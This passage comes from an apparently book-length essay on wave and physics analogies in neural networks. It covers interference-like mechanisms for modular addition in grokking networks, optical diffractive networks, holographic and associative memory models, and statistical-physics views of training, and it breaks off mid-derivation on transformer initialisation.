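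Nanda and colleagues write that the cosine waves "constructively interfere" at the right answer and interfere destructively everywhere else. The description is accurate, with the candidate answers corresponding to positions on the screen in a two-slit experiment. But the waves differ in frequency, so this last step is more like the formation of a laser pulse than two-slit interference. The two-slit formula applies to an earlier step.

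A network needs surprisingly few frequencies. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, considered m frequencies picked at random. They proved that the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Four frequencies are enough for at least an even chance of a gap above 0.1m when p is 113, and twelve are enough when p is a million. In the trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus.

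### A squared sum

The identity for cos(A + B) contains products, whereas a neuron adds its inputs. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, showed how to get the products from a simple network whose neurons square their totals instead of applying ReLU. Gromov wrote down weights that solve the task. Each hidden neuron receives cos(A + φ₁) + cos(B + φ₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ are phases stored in its weights. Squaring this gives the two separate squares and a cross term:

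2 cos(A + φ₁) cos(B + φ₂) = cos(A + B + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(A − B + φ₁ − φ₂)

The two-slit formula gets its interference term from the same product. The phases of both light waves advance together, through hundreds of trillions of cycles a second, so the part that depends on their sum averages to zero on the screen. The part that depends on their difference remains and produces the fringes. For modular addition, the network has to keep the sum part and remove the difference part instead.

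The network isolates the useful term through a second round of interference, between neurons. A neuron with frequency k contributes to candidate c through an output weight of cos(2πkc/p + φ₃). Gromov's solution requires φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. The phases then drop out of the useful term, so it is the same for every neuron of that frequency and builds up when their contributions are added. All the other terms keep a leftover phase, and if the phases are random, these terms largely cancel across many neurons. Wider networks are therefore more accurate. The networks Gromov trained came close to this solution, with φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered tightly around zero.

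He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied networks that use the same weights for both inputs, so that φ₁ and φ₂ are equal. Some of the unwanted terms then survive. Suppose each frequency has three neurons, with input phases of 0°, 60° and 120° and output phases twice as large. Every term that still contains a phase cancels, which leaves an average per neuron of

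½ cos(A + B − C) + ¼ cos(2A − C) + ¼ cos(2B − C)

where C is the angle for candidate c. Besides the true peak at a + b, there are false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, adding up frequencies 1, 2 and 3 gives the right answer 1.25. The candidates 3 (from 5 + 5) and 1 (from 4 + 4) get 0.375, and the other four get −0.5. He and colleagues proved the general result, in which the true peak is always higher than the false ones.

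ReLU doesn't square its input, which was one reason to doubt that ordinary networks could work like two slits. But ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and when the phases are balanced, the x/2 parts cancel across neurons. The remaining |x|/2 parts depend on the size of each neuron's summed input but not its sign, just as the brightness of light depends on the size of the wave's amplitude but not its sign. He et al. tested this by replacing the activation function in a trained ReLU network without retraining it. With |x|, x² or x⁴, the network still got every sum right. With x or x³, which change sign when x does, accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly chance for a modulus of 23.

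### Evidence from the weights

Gromov's formulas show that a network could add in this way, and their close match with trained networks suggests that some do. Nanda and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, to the weights a trained network uses to encode its inputs. Only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present, and later parts of the network used 5 of them.

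The weights that convert the 512 hidden activations into scores had an equally simple form. Ten directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each of the five frequencies, reproduced these weights with an error below 0.55%. When the researchers measured the activations along each direction, the cosine or sine of the summed angle accounted for 93–98% of the variation, which showed that the weights were converting these waves into scores.

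They also intervened on these parts. Removing the ten directions from the activations raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores worsened performance, while keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas of sines and cosines raised the loss by just 3%.

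Damage alone would be weak evidence. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, added the missing control. They trained networks on sums modulo 31, for which there are 15 frequencies, and ranked the frequencies by their strength in the first-layer weights. They then kept or removed the strongest ones and compared the results with random choices. The table gives the average accuracy of five networks on unseen sums:

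| Number of frequencies | Keep strongest | Keep random | Remove strongest | Remove random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 57% | 21% | 44% | 83% |
| 8 | 97% | 58% | 6% | 44% |
| 12 | 100% | 90% | 2% | 13% |

A formula made of the right cosines explained only 57% of the variation in these networks' scores, compared with 95% for the transformer, although the formula alone still gave the right answer to every unseen sum. The unexplained part varied a good deal between training runs, so it is probably not a second method that the networks share.

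### Waves before the sudden jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they could follow them through training with two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the scores. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those five have been removed.

For about the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised. Its excluded loss fell along with its ordinary training loss, so it wasn't yet relying on the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was starting to rely on the waves, but its performance on unseen sums hadn't improved. That performance improved over the next 4,600 epochs, as weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks weights during training, removed what was left of the memorised solution. The sudden improvement therefore followed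 a long, gradual change inside the network.

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found usable phases even earlier. Swaroop examined ReLU networks trained on sums modulo 97 when they had memorised 99% of the training sums but got essentially none of the unseen sums right. From each neuron, Swaroop took only the main frequency and the phases of its two sets of input weights and its output weights, then built a new network from clean waves with those values. The new network answered 85% of the unseen sums correctly. The same procedure on random weights gave about 1%, the level of guessing.

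Swaroop also trained networks on data in which 30% of the labels were wrong. These networks never generalised and ended with an accuracy of 0.4%, but networks rebuilt from their phases reached 95.8%. The original networks therefore had the right phases, but this doesn't show that they were using them. Rebuilding also helped by making all the waves equally strong. When Swaroop kept the strengths and biases from the moment of memorisation, the rebuilt networks scored only 37–63%. Apparently the phases line up early, and the balance needed for good cancellation comes later.

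In Swaroop's ReLU networks, the input weights were close to square waves, which switch between a high and a low value, rather than cosines. The networks with the activation function tanh also learned the task, but their phases followed Gromov's condition only up to a half turn, and rebuilding them failed completely, so they must combine their waves somewhat differently.

According to He and colleagues, chance determines which frequency a neuron ends up with. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. All the frequencies grow at the same time, but a frequency grows faster if it starts out strong and if its output phase is already close to twice its input phase. The frequency that gets ahead grows faster still and eventually dominates the neuron.

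In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain why waves appear without assuming them at the start. Adding a fixed number a shifts every b by a places around the circle. Waves are the patterns that change only in phase under all such shifts. Early in training, these shifts dominate the equations for the weights, so each frequency grows nearly independently of the others. Wang and colleagues tested simplified equations on a network with p = 7 and 50 neurons. About half the neurons developed a main frequency, and the simplified equations correctly predicted that frequency for 93% of them.

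In Sager and colleagues' experiments, some training methods only ever memorised, but every method that grokked produced the cosine algorithm. The number of neurons involved depended on the training method, so it isn't a reliable guide to what the task requires. Standard training used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, while a version that gave each neuron an equally strong learning signal used 254.

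### The clock and the pizza

Networks that arrange numbers on a circle can add them in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on sums modulo 59 and described two algorithms that start from the same circles. The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues also describe, adds the angles, so the result stays on the circle. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which usually falls inside the circle.

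On a 12-hour clock, 11 + 1, 10 + 2 and 4 + 8 all make 12. The midpoint of each pair lies on the vertical line through 12 and 6, so this line identifies the answer. Each other answer has its own line at a different angle, and together the lines cut the circle into slices. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

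For one frequency, the pizza score is the clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor comes from adding two waves. Two waves of amplitude 1 with a phase difference δ combine into a wave of amplitude 2|cos(δ/2)|, and here δ is 2πk(a − b)/p. The differences a − b at which the pizza algorithm fails therefore correspond to dark fringes, where the waves cancel. With p = 59 and k = 3, the first is at a difference of about 9.8, and they repeat every 59/3, or about 19.7. With k = 17, they repeat about every 3.5. Nobody checked for a spacing law of this kind in the skeleton-finding network.

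When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network's input weights, its accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences between the two inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. The formula explained more than 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Overall accuracy was only 32.8% with one circle but 91.4% with three, since circles with different frequencies have their dark fringes in different places.

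Zhong and colleagues also distinguished the two kinds of network by measuring how much of the variation in the right answer's score remained when the difference between the inputs was fixed. The fraction was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. They could also move from one kind to the other by changing the strength of attention, the part of a transformer that lets the content of one token affect how much another contributes. Attention can multiply its inputs, which the clock algorithm requires, whereas the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values.

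The two formulas also produce similar scores. When Sager and colleagues generated artificial scores from each, they found that each formula explained 81% of the variation in the other's scores, so they needed additional tests to rule out the pizza algorithm in their own networks.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed how different the two algorithms are. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, they analysed hundreds of networks, along with a clock and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They looked at all the neurons of one frequency together, just before the activation function. In both published networks, the inputs formed the same flat disc that comes from adding two points on a circle. They concluded that the clock, as described, "does not occur naturally in practice".

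A clear difference appeared only in networks that receive a and b through separate weights. In these networks, the phases for the two inputs can vary independently, the disc becomes a four-dimensional shape called a torus, and the neurons as a group respond about equally strongly whatever the difference between a and b. This probably explains why Sager and colleagues, whose networks have separate weights, found no sign of the pizza. McCracken and colleagues regard all of these as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

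Both sides may be partly right, because Zhong and colleagues mainly compared the networks' outputs, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared an intermediate stage. The dispute is about which quantities interfere and where, but every proposal includes frequencies, phases and cancellation.

Not every network that can add has these circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to full accuracy met their strict standard for circular input weights, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and their algorithms remain largely unexplained.

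### What the word "wave" adds

The trigonometry is a complete explanation by itself. Someone who knew no optics could read the frequencies from the weights, add up the cosines and predict the network's answer. Nothing in the network travels or oscillates in time, and its "wavelength" is a distance along a list of numbers.

Even so, the analogy meets the conditions of the five-part test. Frequency and phase are measurable, and the same definitions apply to networks with other moduli. They follow the laws of adding and squaring waves to a good approximation. The pizza formula predicts failures at particular differences, which a memorised table of answers would not. Removing the waves has the expected effects, and so does changing how the neurons respond to the sign of their totals. The account also changes with the task. For a² + b², the weights in Gromov's solution follow cos(2πka²/p) instead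 of cos(2πka/p).

Thinking in waves also suggests reversing a frequency's phase, a sharper intervention than removing the frequency. In the p = 7 example, removing frequency 1 leaves the right answer to 5 + 4 with a score of 2, well ahead of the best wrong answers at 0.4. Reversing the phase of frequency 1 instead lowers the right answer's score to 1 and raises the scores of candidates 5 and 6 to 1.3, so the network should now give one of those.

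But waves are not the most general explanation. Wang and colleagues applied their method to the task of XORing each pair of digits in two binary numbers, and predicted that the weights would form patterns of +1 and −1 instead of waves. When they trained a network on the numbers 0 to 63, the neurons that grew each concentrated on one such pattern.

For the numbers 0 to 3, there are three such patterns: (+1, +1, −1, −1), (+1, −1, +1, −1) and (+1, −1, −1, +1). We score a candidate c by multiplying the values for a, b and c in each pattern and adding the three products. The right answer gets 3 and every wrong one gets −1. The contributions reinforce and cancel as they do in modular addition, but without any angle or wavelength. The two tasks share a symmetry, which takes the form of waves when numbers wrap around a circle.

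This also limits how far the result is likely to extend, because most tasks have no such symmetry. Even for p = 7 there are about 10⁴¹ ways to fill in a table of answers, nearly all of them random, and a network cannot generalise from part of a random table. Gromov notes that some simple formulas are also too hard, such as a³ + ab² + b, which networks failed to learn even from more than 90% of the examples. In Sager and colleagues' experiments, a network that had learned addition in the standard way learned subtraction in 640 epochs, compared with 1,410 from scratch, but it needed 1,800 epochs to learn multiplication, compared with 1,200 from scratch.

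Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their progress measures are specific to small networks on one task. Larger models contain many more circuits and solve much harder problems. If researchers found periodic weights in a language model, they would have good reason to look for this mechanism there, but they would have to repeat the tests on that model, starting with whether its method of addition is closer to the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

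## Networks made of light and the hologram model of memory

An optical neural network computes with light, so it works by physical interference even before training, whereas a network that adds modulo 113 has to learn its waves. The optical network's interference comes from the device's design, so it doesn't explain what training added.

### Computing with diffraction

*All-Optical Machine Learning Using Diffractive Deep Neural Networks* (2018) described a network made of thin sheets, each divided into small cells. Each cell shifts the phase of the light that passes through it. The light then spreads by diffraction, so each cell in the next sheet receives waves from many cells in the previous sheet, and these waves interfere. Behind the last sheet, detectors measure the light's intensity at several places, one for each possible answer, and the brightest place is the network's answer.

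Training adjusts the phase shifts in a simulation of the light on an ordinary computer. The researchers trained a five-layer design on about 55,000 images of handwritten digits. According to the review *Metadevices that compute* (2026), 3D-printed sheets then classified digits with terahertz waves, which lie between microwaves and infrared light. The sheets use no power, though the light source and detectors do. A later microwave device has programmable layers, so users can retrain it in place for a new task.

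### Computing with laser beams

Anteneh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Laser interferometry as a robust neuromorphic platform for machine learning*, designed a network around an interferometer, which splits and recombines laser beams so that they interfere. In each layer, every input number sets the phase shift of one beam. The device adds a fixed wave to each beam, much as a neuron adds its bias. Beam splitters, which are partly transparent mirrors, then mix the beams in pairs, in proportions that act as the weights. Training adjusts these proportions and the added waves.

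Like any neural network, this one needs a non-linear step, which a beam splitter can't provide because it only adds the beams that meet in it. Special materials can provide one, but they are hard to use at low power. Anteneh and colleagues avoid them by encoding the data in the phases, an idea they credit to other recent work. Shifting a wave by an angle x multiplies one component of it by cos x. Shifts of 0°, 60° and 120° multiply it by 1, 0.5 and −0.5, so equal steps in the input produce unequal steps in that component.

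Two beams and one beam splitter are enough for a small example. Let an input of 0 leave a beam at amplitude 1, and let an input of 1 shift it by 180°, which makes it −1. An even beam splitter sends the sum of the two, divided by √2, to a detector, which measures the square:

| Inputs | Beams after the phase shifts | Intensity with nothing added | Intensity with 1 added to each beam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
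| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 2 | 0 |

If darkness counts as 1, the device with nothing added computes XOR, because it is dark exactly when the inputs differ. Adding 1 to each beam makes it compute AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The beams interfere by the same formula in both cases, and only the added waves differ.

The full-sized networks performed well on examples they had not been trained on:

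| Task | Beams | Trained settings | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 8,576 | 98.19% |
| Seven vowels, spoken by 37 people | 12 | 270 | 98.46% |
| Three species of iris | 4 | 42 | 94.67% |

They also reached 100% on three small problems that no straight dividing line can solve, including a version of XOR. These results used detectors that measure the signed value of the wave. With detectors that measure intensity instead, accuracy on the digits was 97.08%.

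The physics explains a good deal about this device. It gives an exact rule for training a beam splitter in place. One measures the output with the splitter's angle 90° higher and 90° lower, and half the difference is the slope that gradient descent needs. If the output is cos θ, the rule correctly gives −sin θ. The physics also predicts how lost light weakens the waves. When the network lost half its light after every layer, it still fitted a cubic curve almost as well as it did without the loss, because training had made some of the added waves larger.

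None of this explains why one network recognises digits and another vowels. Both work by interference, as does a device with random settings, so saying this fails the part of the five-part test that requires a different explanation after different training. An explanation of the digit network has to refer to its 8,576 trained settings.

All of these results come from simulations on an ordinary computer, which calculated the interference without any light beams, so the learned ability evidently doesn't depend on physical waves. The task doesn't require the arithmetic of interference either, since an ordinary ReLU network with 8,970 parameters scored 96.94% on the same digits.

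### Reading the settings

Trained optical layers often look like random patterns, so knowing the physics doesn't make them easy to interpret. *Physically interpretable diffractive optical networks for high-dimensional vortex mode sorting* (2024) studied a network that sorts light beams by how their wavefronts twist. After training, the researchers worked out which mathematical operation each layer performed. From this, they could determine how to adapt the network to changes in the physical set-up without retraining it.

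*Analysis of Diffractive Neural Networks for Seeing Through Random Diffusers* (2022) went further by removing parts of the networks it studied. These networks form images of objects hidden behind a diffuser, a sheet that scrambles light as frosted glass does. Their layers contained circular "phase islands". When the researchers flattened everything outside the islands, the networks could still image an object with no diffuser in the way, so the islands are enough for that task. Networks trained on finer-grained diffusers had fewer islands and more rapidly varying detail, so an explanation based on the islands also changes with the training, unlike one based on interference alone.

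The settings don't have to come from training. *Broadband, compact, and training-free optical processors for parallel image classification* (2026) reports a silver surface for recognising digits. It combines ten wavy gratings, one for each digit, each turned 18° from the last. The researchers calculated the design directly and made a different surface for recognising clothes.

*Photonic AI* (2026) points out that manufacturing can't reproduce every trained phase exactly, and that several different trained patterns may produce the same physical object. Explaining what a finished device does may therefore require measuring the device instead of relying on the computer file used to make it.

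Networks made of very different materials can also learn in similar ways. In *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent*, Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues (2025) built a network of 32 electronic resistors that adjust themselves without a digital processor. As training data became scarcer relative to the number of resistors, one measure of error on new examples first rose and then fell sharply, a pattern called double descent that is familiar from digital networks. Digital networks with seven or eight trainable parameters matched the resistors' curve best. The two kinds of network are similar in how they fit data, and neither uses light.

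### Why holograms looked like memories

In the 1960s, some scientists proposed that the brain stores memories as holograms. The physicist Dennis Gabor had invented holography in 1948, and the laser later made it practical. A hologram of two objects forms when light from the same laser scatters off both and interferes at a photographic plate.

Let a and b be the complex amplitudes of the waves from the two objects at some point on the plate. The plate records the intensity |a + b|². If one later removes the first object and shines light from the second through the developed plate, the recorded pattern multiplies the wave b:

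|a + b|² × b = (|a|² + |b|²)b + |b|²a + b²a*

The term |b|²a has the form of the wave that came from the missing object, so a viewer sees that object again. The first term is the wave from the object still present. The last term adds noise; it contains a*, which is a with the sign of its angle reversed.

This behaviour resembles memory in several ways. Part of a scene recalls the rest. Each point on the plate receives light from every part of both objects, so damage to the plate blurs the whole image instead of deleting one piece. One plate can also store several pairs of objects.

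The psychologist Karl Lashley had found something similar in rats that had learned to run mazes. After he removed some of their brain tissue, their performance depended on how much he had taken, not where it came from. In *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, Willshaw (1971) writes that the physicist P. J. van Heerden was apparently the first to connect holograms with such theories, in 1963. The neuroscientist Karl Pribram became a leading advocate of the idea.

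### The Holophone

In 1968, Christopher Longuet-Higgins proposed a version of the hologram for signals that unfold in time, such as a tune. His Holophone is a bank of resonators, each tuned to a narrow range of frequencies, like the strings of a piano, and each connected to an amplifier. To record a signal, the device measures how much energy each resonator absorbs and raises the gain of that resonator's amplifier in proportion. Playing part of the signal into the device then makes it produce the continuation at the right time.

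This is surprising, because the gains record each frequency's strength but not its phase. The strengths are equivalent to the signal's autocorrelation, which measures how closely the signal matches a copy of itself shifted by each possible delay. When a cue arrives, the Holophone in effect adds up many shifted copies of the recorded signal, weighting each by how well the cue matches the signal at that shift. The match is perfect at the correct shift. At other shifts an irregular signal matches only by chance, and these copies form the noise.

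For random signals, the quality of the recall is approximately

signal-to-noise ratio = length of the cue ÷ total length of the recorded signals

The ratio compares the power of the wanted signal with that of the noise. In a computer simulation with one recorded signal of 801 random values, a cue of 400 values, about half the signal, gave a ratio of 0.51, close to the predicted 0.50. The noise therefore had about twice the power of the recalled part. Since a cue can't be longer than the record it comes from, the ratio can't rise above 1. Willshaw concluded that the Holophone doesn't recall signals from partial cues very well. A brain that worked this way would also need many circuits that each stay sharply tuned to one frequency.

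Willshaw then wrote the Holophone as a sequence of matrix multiplications. The first splits the cue into frequencies, the second applies the stored gains, and the third turns the result back into a signal. The gains occupy only the diagonal of the middle matrix. If the off-diagonal entries also store products between different frequencies, the first and last steps cancel out of the equations. The device then takes the dot product of each stored signal with the cue, multiplies the signal by that number, and adds up the results.

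For five signals of 200 values and a cue of 100, the Holophone's ratio is 100/1,000, or 0.1. The new version divides the length of the cue by the number of other signals, which gives 100/4, or 25. This improvement requires storing far more numbers and presenting the cue in its original position. The remaining noise comes from chance overlaps between the cue and the other signals. The same kind of overlap produces feature interference in the toy model of superposition, which involves no waves.

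### Pinholes and lamplight

In *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (1969), Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins argued that other devices could improve on the hologram's attractive features. They started from Gabor's observation that any system able to correlate two patterns can imitate a hologram of this kind. Their Correlograph needs only a lamp, a lens and some black cards.

Suppose one card has two pinholes and another has three. Light passing through both cards makes up to six spots on a screen, one for each pairing of a hole in the first card with a hole in the second. A lens directs light from all pairs with the same separation to the same spot. Punching a hole in a third card wherever a spot falls stores the association. Shining light back through the third card and the three-hole card recalls the first pattern. Up to 18 rays come out. Six of them meet in two groups of three, at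 the positions of the original two pinholes, and the rest generally land singly. A detector that responds only where three rays meet recovers the pattern exactly.

The lamp's light is incoherent, so its rays never cancel and the Correlograph has no optical interference. It adds a threshold, which removes weak unwanted signals much as ReLU does in the triangle of features. In a simulation with 256 positions and eight holes per pattern, the theoretical capacity was about 2.8 stored pairs. Two pairs were recalled perfectly, but storing a third produced one or two stray spots in three of the six patterns.

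### An Associative Net by hand

The Associative Net replaces the cards with a grid of input lines and output lines, with a switch wherever they cross. To store a pair of patterns, one activates the lines for both patterns and turns on every switch where two active lines cross. These switches stay on.

The 1969 paper, which Willshaw bound into the thesis, gives an example with eight lines in each direction and four pairs of patterns:

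- Inputs 1, 2, 3 go with outputs 4, 6, 7.
- Inputs 2, 5, 8 go with outputs 1, 5, 7.
- Inputs 2, 4, 6 go with outputs 2, 3, 6.
- Inputs 1, 3, 7 go with outputs 3, 4, 8.

Storing a pair turns on up to nine switches, but some pairs share a switch, so only 32 of the 64 end up on. Input 5 connects to outputs 1, 5 and 7. Input 2 belongs to three pairs and connects to every output except 8.

For recall, each active input sends a pulse through all its switches that are on, and an output line fires if it receives three pulses. These are the totals for each cue:

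| Active inputs | Pulses reaching outputs 1 to 8 | Outputs that fire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 5, 8 | 3, 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 3, 0 | 1, 5, 7 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 3, 1, 1, 3, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 1, 3, 7 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 2, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 8 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 3, 3, 1, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 4, 6, 7 |

Only the last row contains an error, the extra output 3. The fourth pair connected inputs 1 and 3 to that output, and the third pair connected input 2 to it. The net produces a response it was not trained to give because separate memories share its switches.

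The net can also give correct answers despite damage or incomplete cues. If the switch between input 5 and output 7 fails, the cue 2, 5, 8 sends only two pulses to output 7. Lowering the threshold to two restores the correct answer, since no unwanted line receives more than one pulse. In the undamaged net, a threshold of two also lets inputs 5 and 8 alone recall outputs 1, 5 and 7. However, with this lower threshold, the cue 1, 2, 3 also wrongly sets off output 8.

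### How much the net can hold

Willshaw and colleagues also calculated how much information such a net can store. Take N lines in each direction, M active lines in every pattern, and R stored pairs chosen at random. The fraction of switches that are on is then

p = 1 − e^(−RM²/N²)

An unwanted output fires only if all M of its switches with the active inputs are on, which has probability p^M. There are nearly N unwanted outputs, so allowing about one error per recall means setting N × p^M equal to 1. Each recalled pattern is worth roughly M × log₂ N bits when M is small compared with N. Putting these together gives

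bits stored per switch = ln p × ln(1 − p) ÷ ln 2

The information stored per switch is largest when half the switches are on, at ln 2, or 0.69 bits. A switch can hold at most one bit, so in the ideal case the net uses 69% of its capacity. The Correlograph reaches the same percentage, but the net can store about N times as many pairs because it has N² switches instead of N positions. Unlike the Correlograph, the net can't recognise a pattern that has moved.

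The 69% figure is a limit for extremely large nets. With a million lines in each direction and 20 active per pattern, the net holds about 1.7 billion pairs, at 0.54 bits per switch. To work reliably after losing half of its active switches, a net of the same size needs 84 active lines per pattern, which cuts its capacity to about 39 million pairs. A net with distributed storage can therefore fail gradually only if the designer leaves much of its capacity unused.

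The Associative Net also translates fairly directly into nerve cells. The input lines can be outgoing fibres, the output lines can be receiving cells, and the switches can be synapses that strengthen when both sides are active. Willshaw found a close match with David Marr's 1969 theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. In that theory, the output lines are large neurons called Purkinje cells, and about 200,000 fibres may influence each one. When Willshaw wrote, nobody had verified that those synapses could change in the required way, so this was still a how-possibly model, but experimenters could tell from it which parts they would have to examine.

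### The case for the holographic view

Van Heerden defended the hologram in *Nature* in 1970. He argued that its signal-to-noise ratio was within a factor of two of the best possible, and that a network of neurons could pass on signals much as an elastic material carries waves. He also objected that the Associative Net couldn't recognise an image that had moved or changed size. Willshaw and colleagues replied that van Heerden's ratio applied to locating a known fragment in a long text, while theirs applied to reconstructing a missing pattern. They doubted that wave-like propagation would fit the non-linear responses of real neurons, but agreed that neither model explained the flexibility of human perception.

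Pribram's later theory, which he called holonomic, is more careful than the popular picture of the brain as one large hologram. Closer to Truth's *Pribram's Holonomic Brain Theory* explains that the theory describes brain activity with Gabor functions, which are ripples that fade out on either side. Each has a frequency and a phase but, like a nerve cell's receptive field, covers only a limited region. Pribram explicitly rejected the inference that a memory must be spread over the entire brain.

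The theory can also be defended against the complaint that brains contain no lasers and perform no Fourier analysis. A text from the Pari Center quotes the vision scientists Russell and Karen De Valois, who compare the brain to an electronic component that multiplies. It is correct to describe the component either as a multiplier or as an arrangement of transistors: "The one level describes the process, the other states the mechanism."

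This is a good reply to anyone who rejects the theory because the brain isn't made of optical parts. But it also means that a successful description in terms of frequencies doesn't reveal the mechanism. A signal's autocorrelation and the strengths of its frequencies contain the same information, so a memory that stores only correlations can always be described in terms of waves. The Correlograph and the Associative Net recall a whole pattern from a partial cue and keep working when damaged, so those abilities are not evidence that a memory uses waves.

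By the 1980s, the word "holographic" no longer had to refer to waves. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, applied it to any model in which every unit helps to store every concept. He rejected both this extreme and its opposite, in which each concept has a single neuron, and favoured a compact code that uses a small number of units for each concept. He still valued much of the holographic work as research into the general properties of networks.

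The holonomic theory makes one claim that goes beyond the Associative Net. *Holonomic Brain Processes* proposes that memory depends on the phases of neural activity as well as on correlations in its strength. An experiment could in principle distinguish the two accounts by disturbing the relative timing of the cells' rhythms during recall without changing the strength of their activity. If phase carries part of the memory, recall should get worse. Recall in an Associative Net would be unaffected as long as the same lines were active and their pulses still arrived close enough together to be counted.

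## What physical analogies are good for, and why they seem to explain more

An analogy can lead to useful research even if it is wrong about the mechanism. Comparing memory to a hologram led Willshaw and colleagues to the Associative Net, although memory turned out not to need waves.

The history of physics has a clearer example of a successful analogy. In 1769, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the chemist Joseph Priestley compared electricity with gravity. A charged hollow sphere exerts no electrical force on anything inside it, and a hollow shell likewise exerts no gravitational force on anything inside it. Physicists already knew why this was true of gravity. Two narrow cones pointing in opposite directions from any point inside the shell each take in a patch of it. If one patch is twice as far away as the other, it has four times the area, but each piece of it pulls only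 a quarter as hard, so the two pulls cancel. This cancellation depends on a force that falls with the square of the distance, so Priestley correctly suggested that electricity also follows an inverse-square law.

### Mechanics for training

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, make the strongest case for borrowing from physics to understand neural networks. They argue that a theory of training is emerging and propose to call it learning mechanics. During training, the gradient moves a network's weights through the space of possible settings, much as a force moves an object. They also note that deep learning researchers now use the methods of physicists, who learn from solvable cases such as the harmonic oscillator, treat a gas as if it had infinitely many particles, and look for simple laws before they can explain them.

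Sometimes the mathematics of physics applies exactly to neural networks. In physics, a continuous symmetry implies a conserved quantity (Noether's theorem). Take a network with only two weights, a and b, whose output is a × b × input. Doubling a and halving b leaves the output the same, so the network has a symmetry. If g is the slope of the error with respect to the product ab, gradient descent with very small steps changes a at the rate −bg and b at the rate −ag. Both a² and b² then change at the rate −2abg, so a² − b² stays constant.

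Suppose training starts from a = 2 and b = 1, and fitting the data requires ab = 6. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this, but a² − b² has to stay at 3, so training ends near a = 2.77 and b = 2.16. The argument also covers larger networks, although the conservation is only approximate in real training, which takes finite, noisy steps. The idea of looking for a conserved quantity came from physics, but the proof uses only the network's equations.

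Statistical physics, which derives the behaviour of matter from its many particles, has supplied even more ideas. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give a dictionary of correspondences and are careful about their limits. Some of the entries are:

| In deep learning | In statistical physics | Where the match weakens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | Energy | The loss depends on the data and can change with the training procedure |
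| Noise from training on a few examples at a time | Temperature | The noise differs between directions and places, so equilibrium formulas may not apply |
| A very large network | A system with infinitely many particles | Real networks are finite |
| A shift from nearly fixed features to newly learned ones | A phase transition | Whether the shift is sharp depends on the model |

In one influential comparison, researchers likened a network's loss to the energy of a spin glass, a disordered magnet, and concluded that training rarely gets stuck in bad solutions when the network is large. Huang and Deng point out that the comparison assumes, among other things, that certain variables are independent, and that nobody has verified these assumptions for practical networks. The comparison may still be useful, but it is a hypothesis, unlike the conserved quantity above.

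### A prediction from a model of random energies

Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) give a detailed example of a successful borrowing from physics in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*. They wanted to know how large a transformer's initial random weights should be for training to work.

In an attention layer, each token gives every token in the text a score. The layer turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, then uses them to form a weighted average:

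proportion for a token = e^score ÷ sum of e^score over all tokens

Before training, the weights are random, so the scores are random too. In 1981 the physicist Bernard Derrida studied a material with a vast number of possible states, each with a random energy. The probability of finding this material in a given state follows the same formula, with minus the energy divided by the temperature in place of the score. The material spreads its time over very many states when it is hot, but freezes into a few below a critical temperature.

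For a text of T tokens, Giorlandino and Goldt write the typical size of a score as β√(ln T), so β measures the scale of the initial weights and acts as an inverse temperature. A short calculation shows where freezing occurs. High scores count exponentially more, but they are also rarer. The two effects balance at scores of about β² ln T, and a bell curve puts roughly

T^(1 − β²/2)

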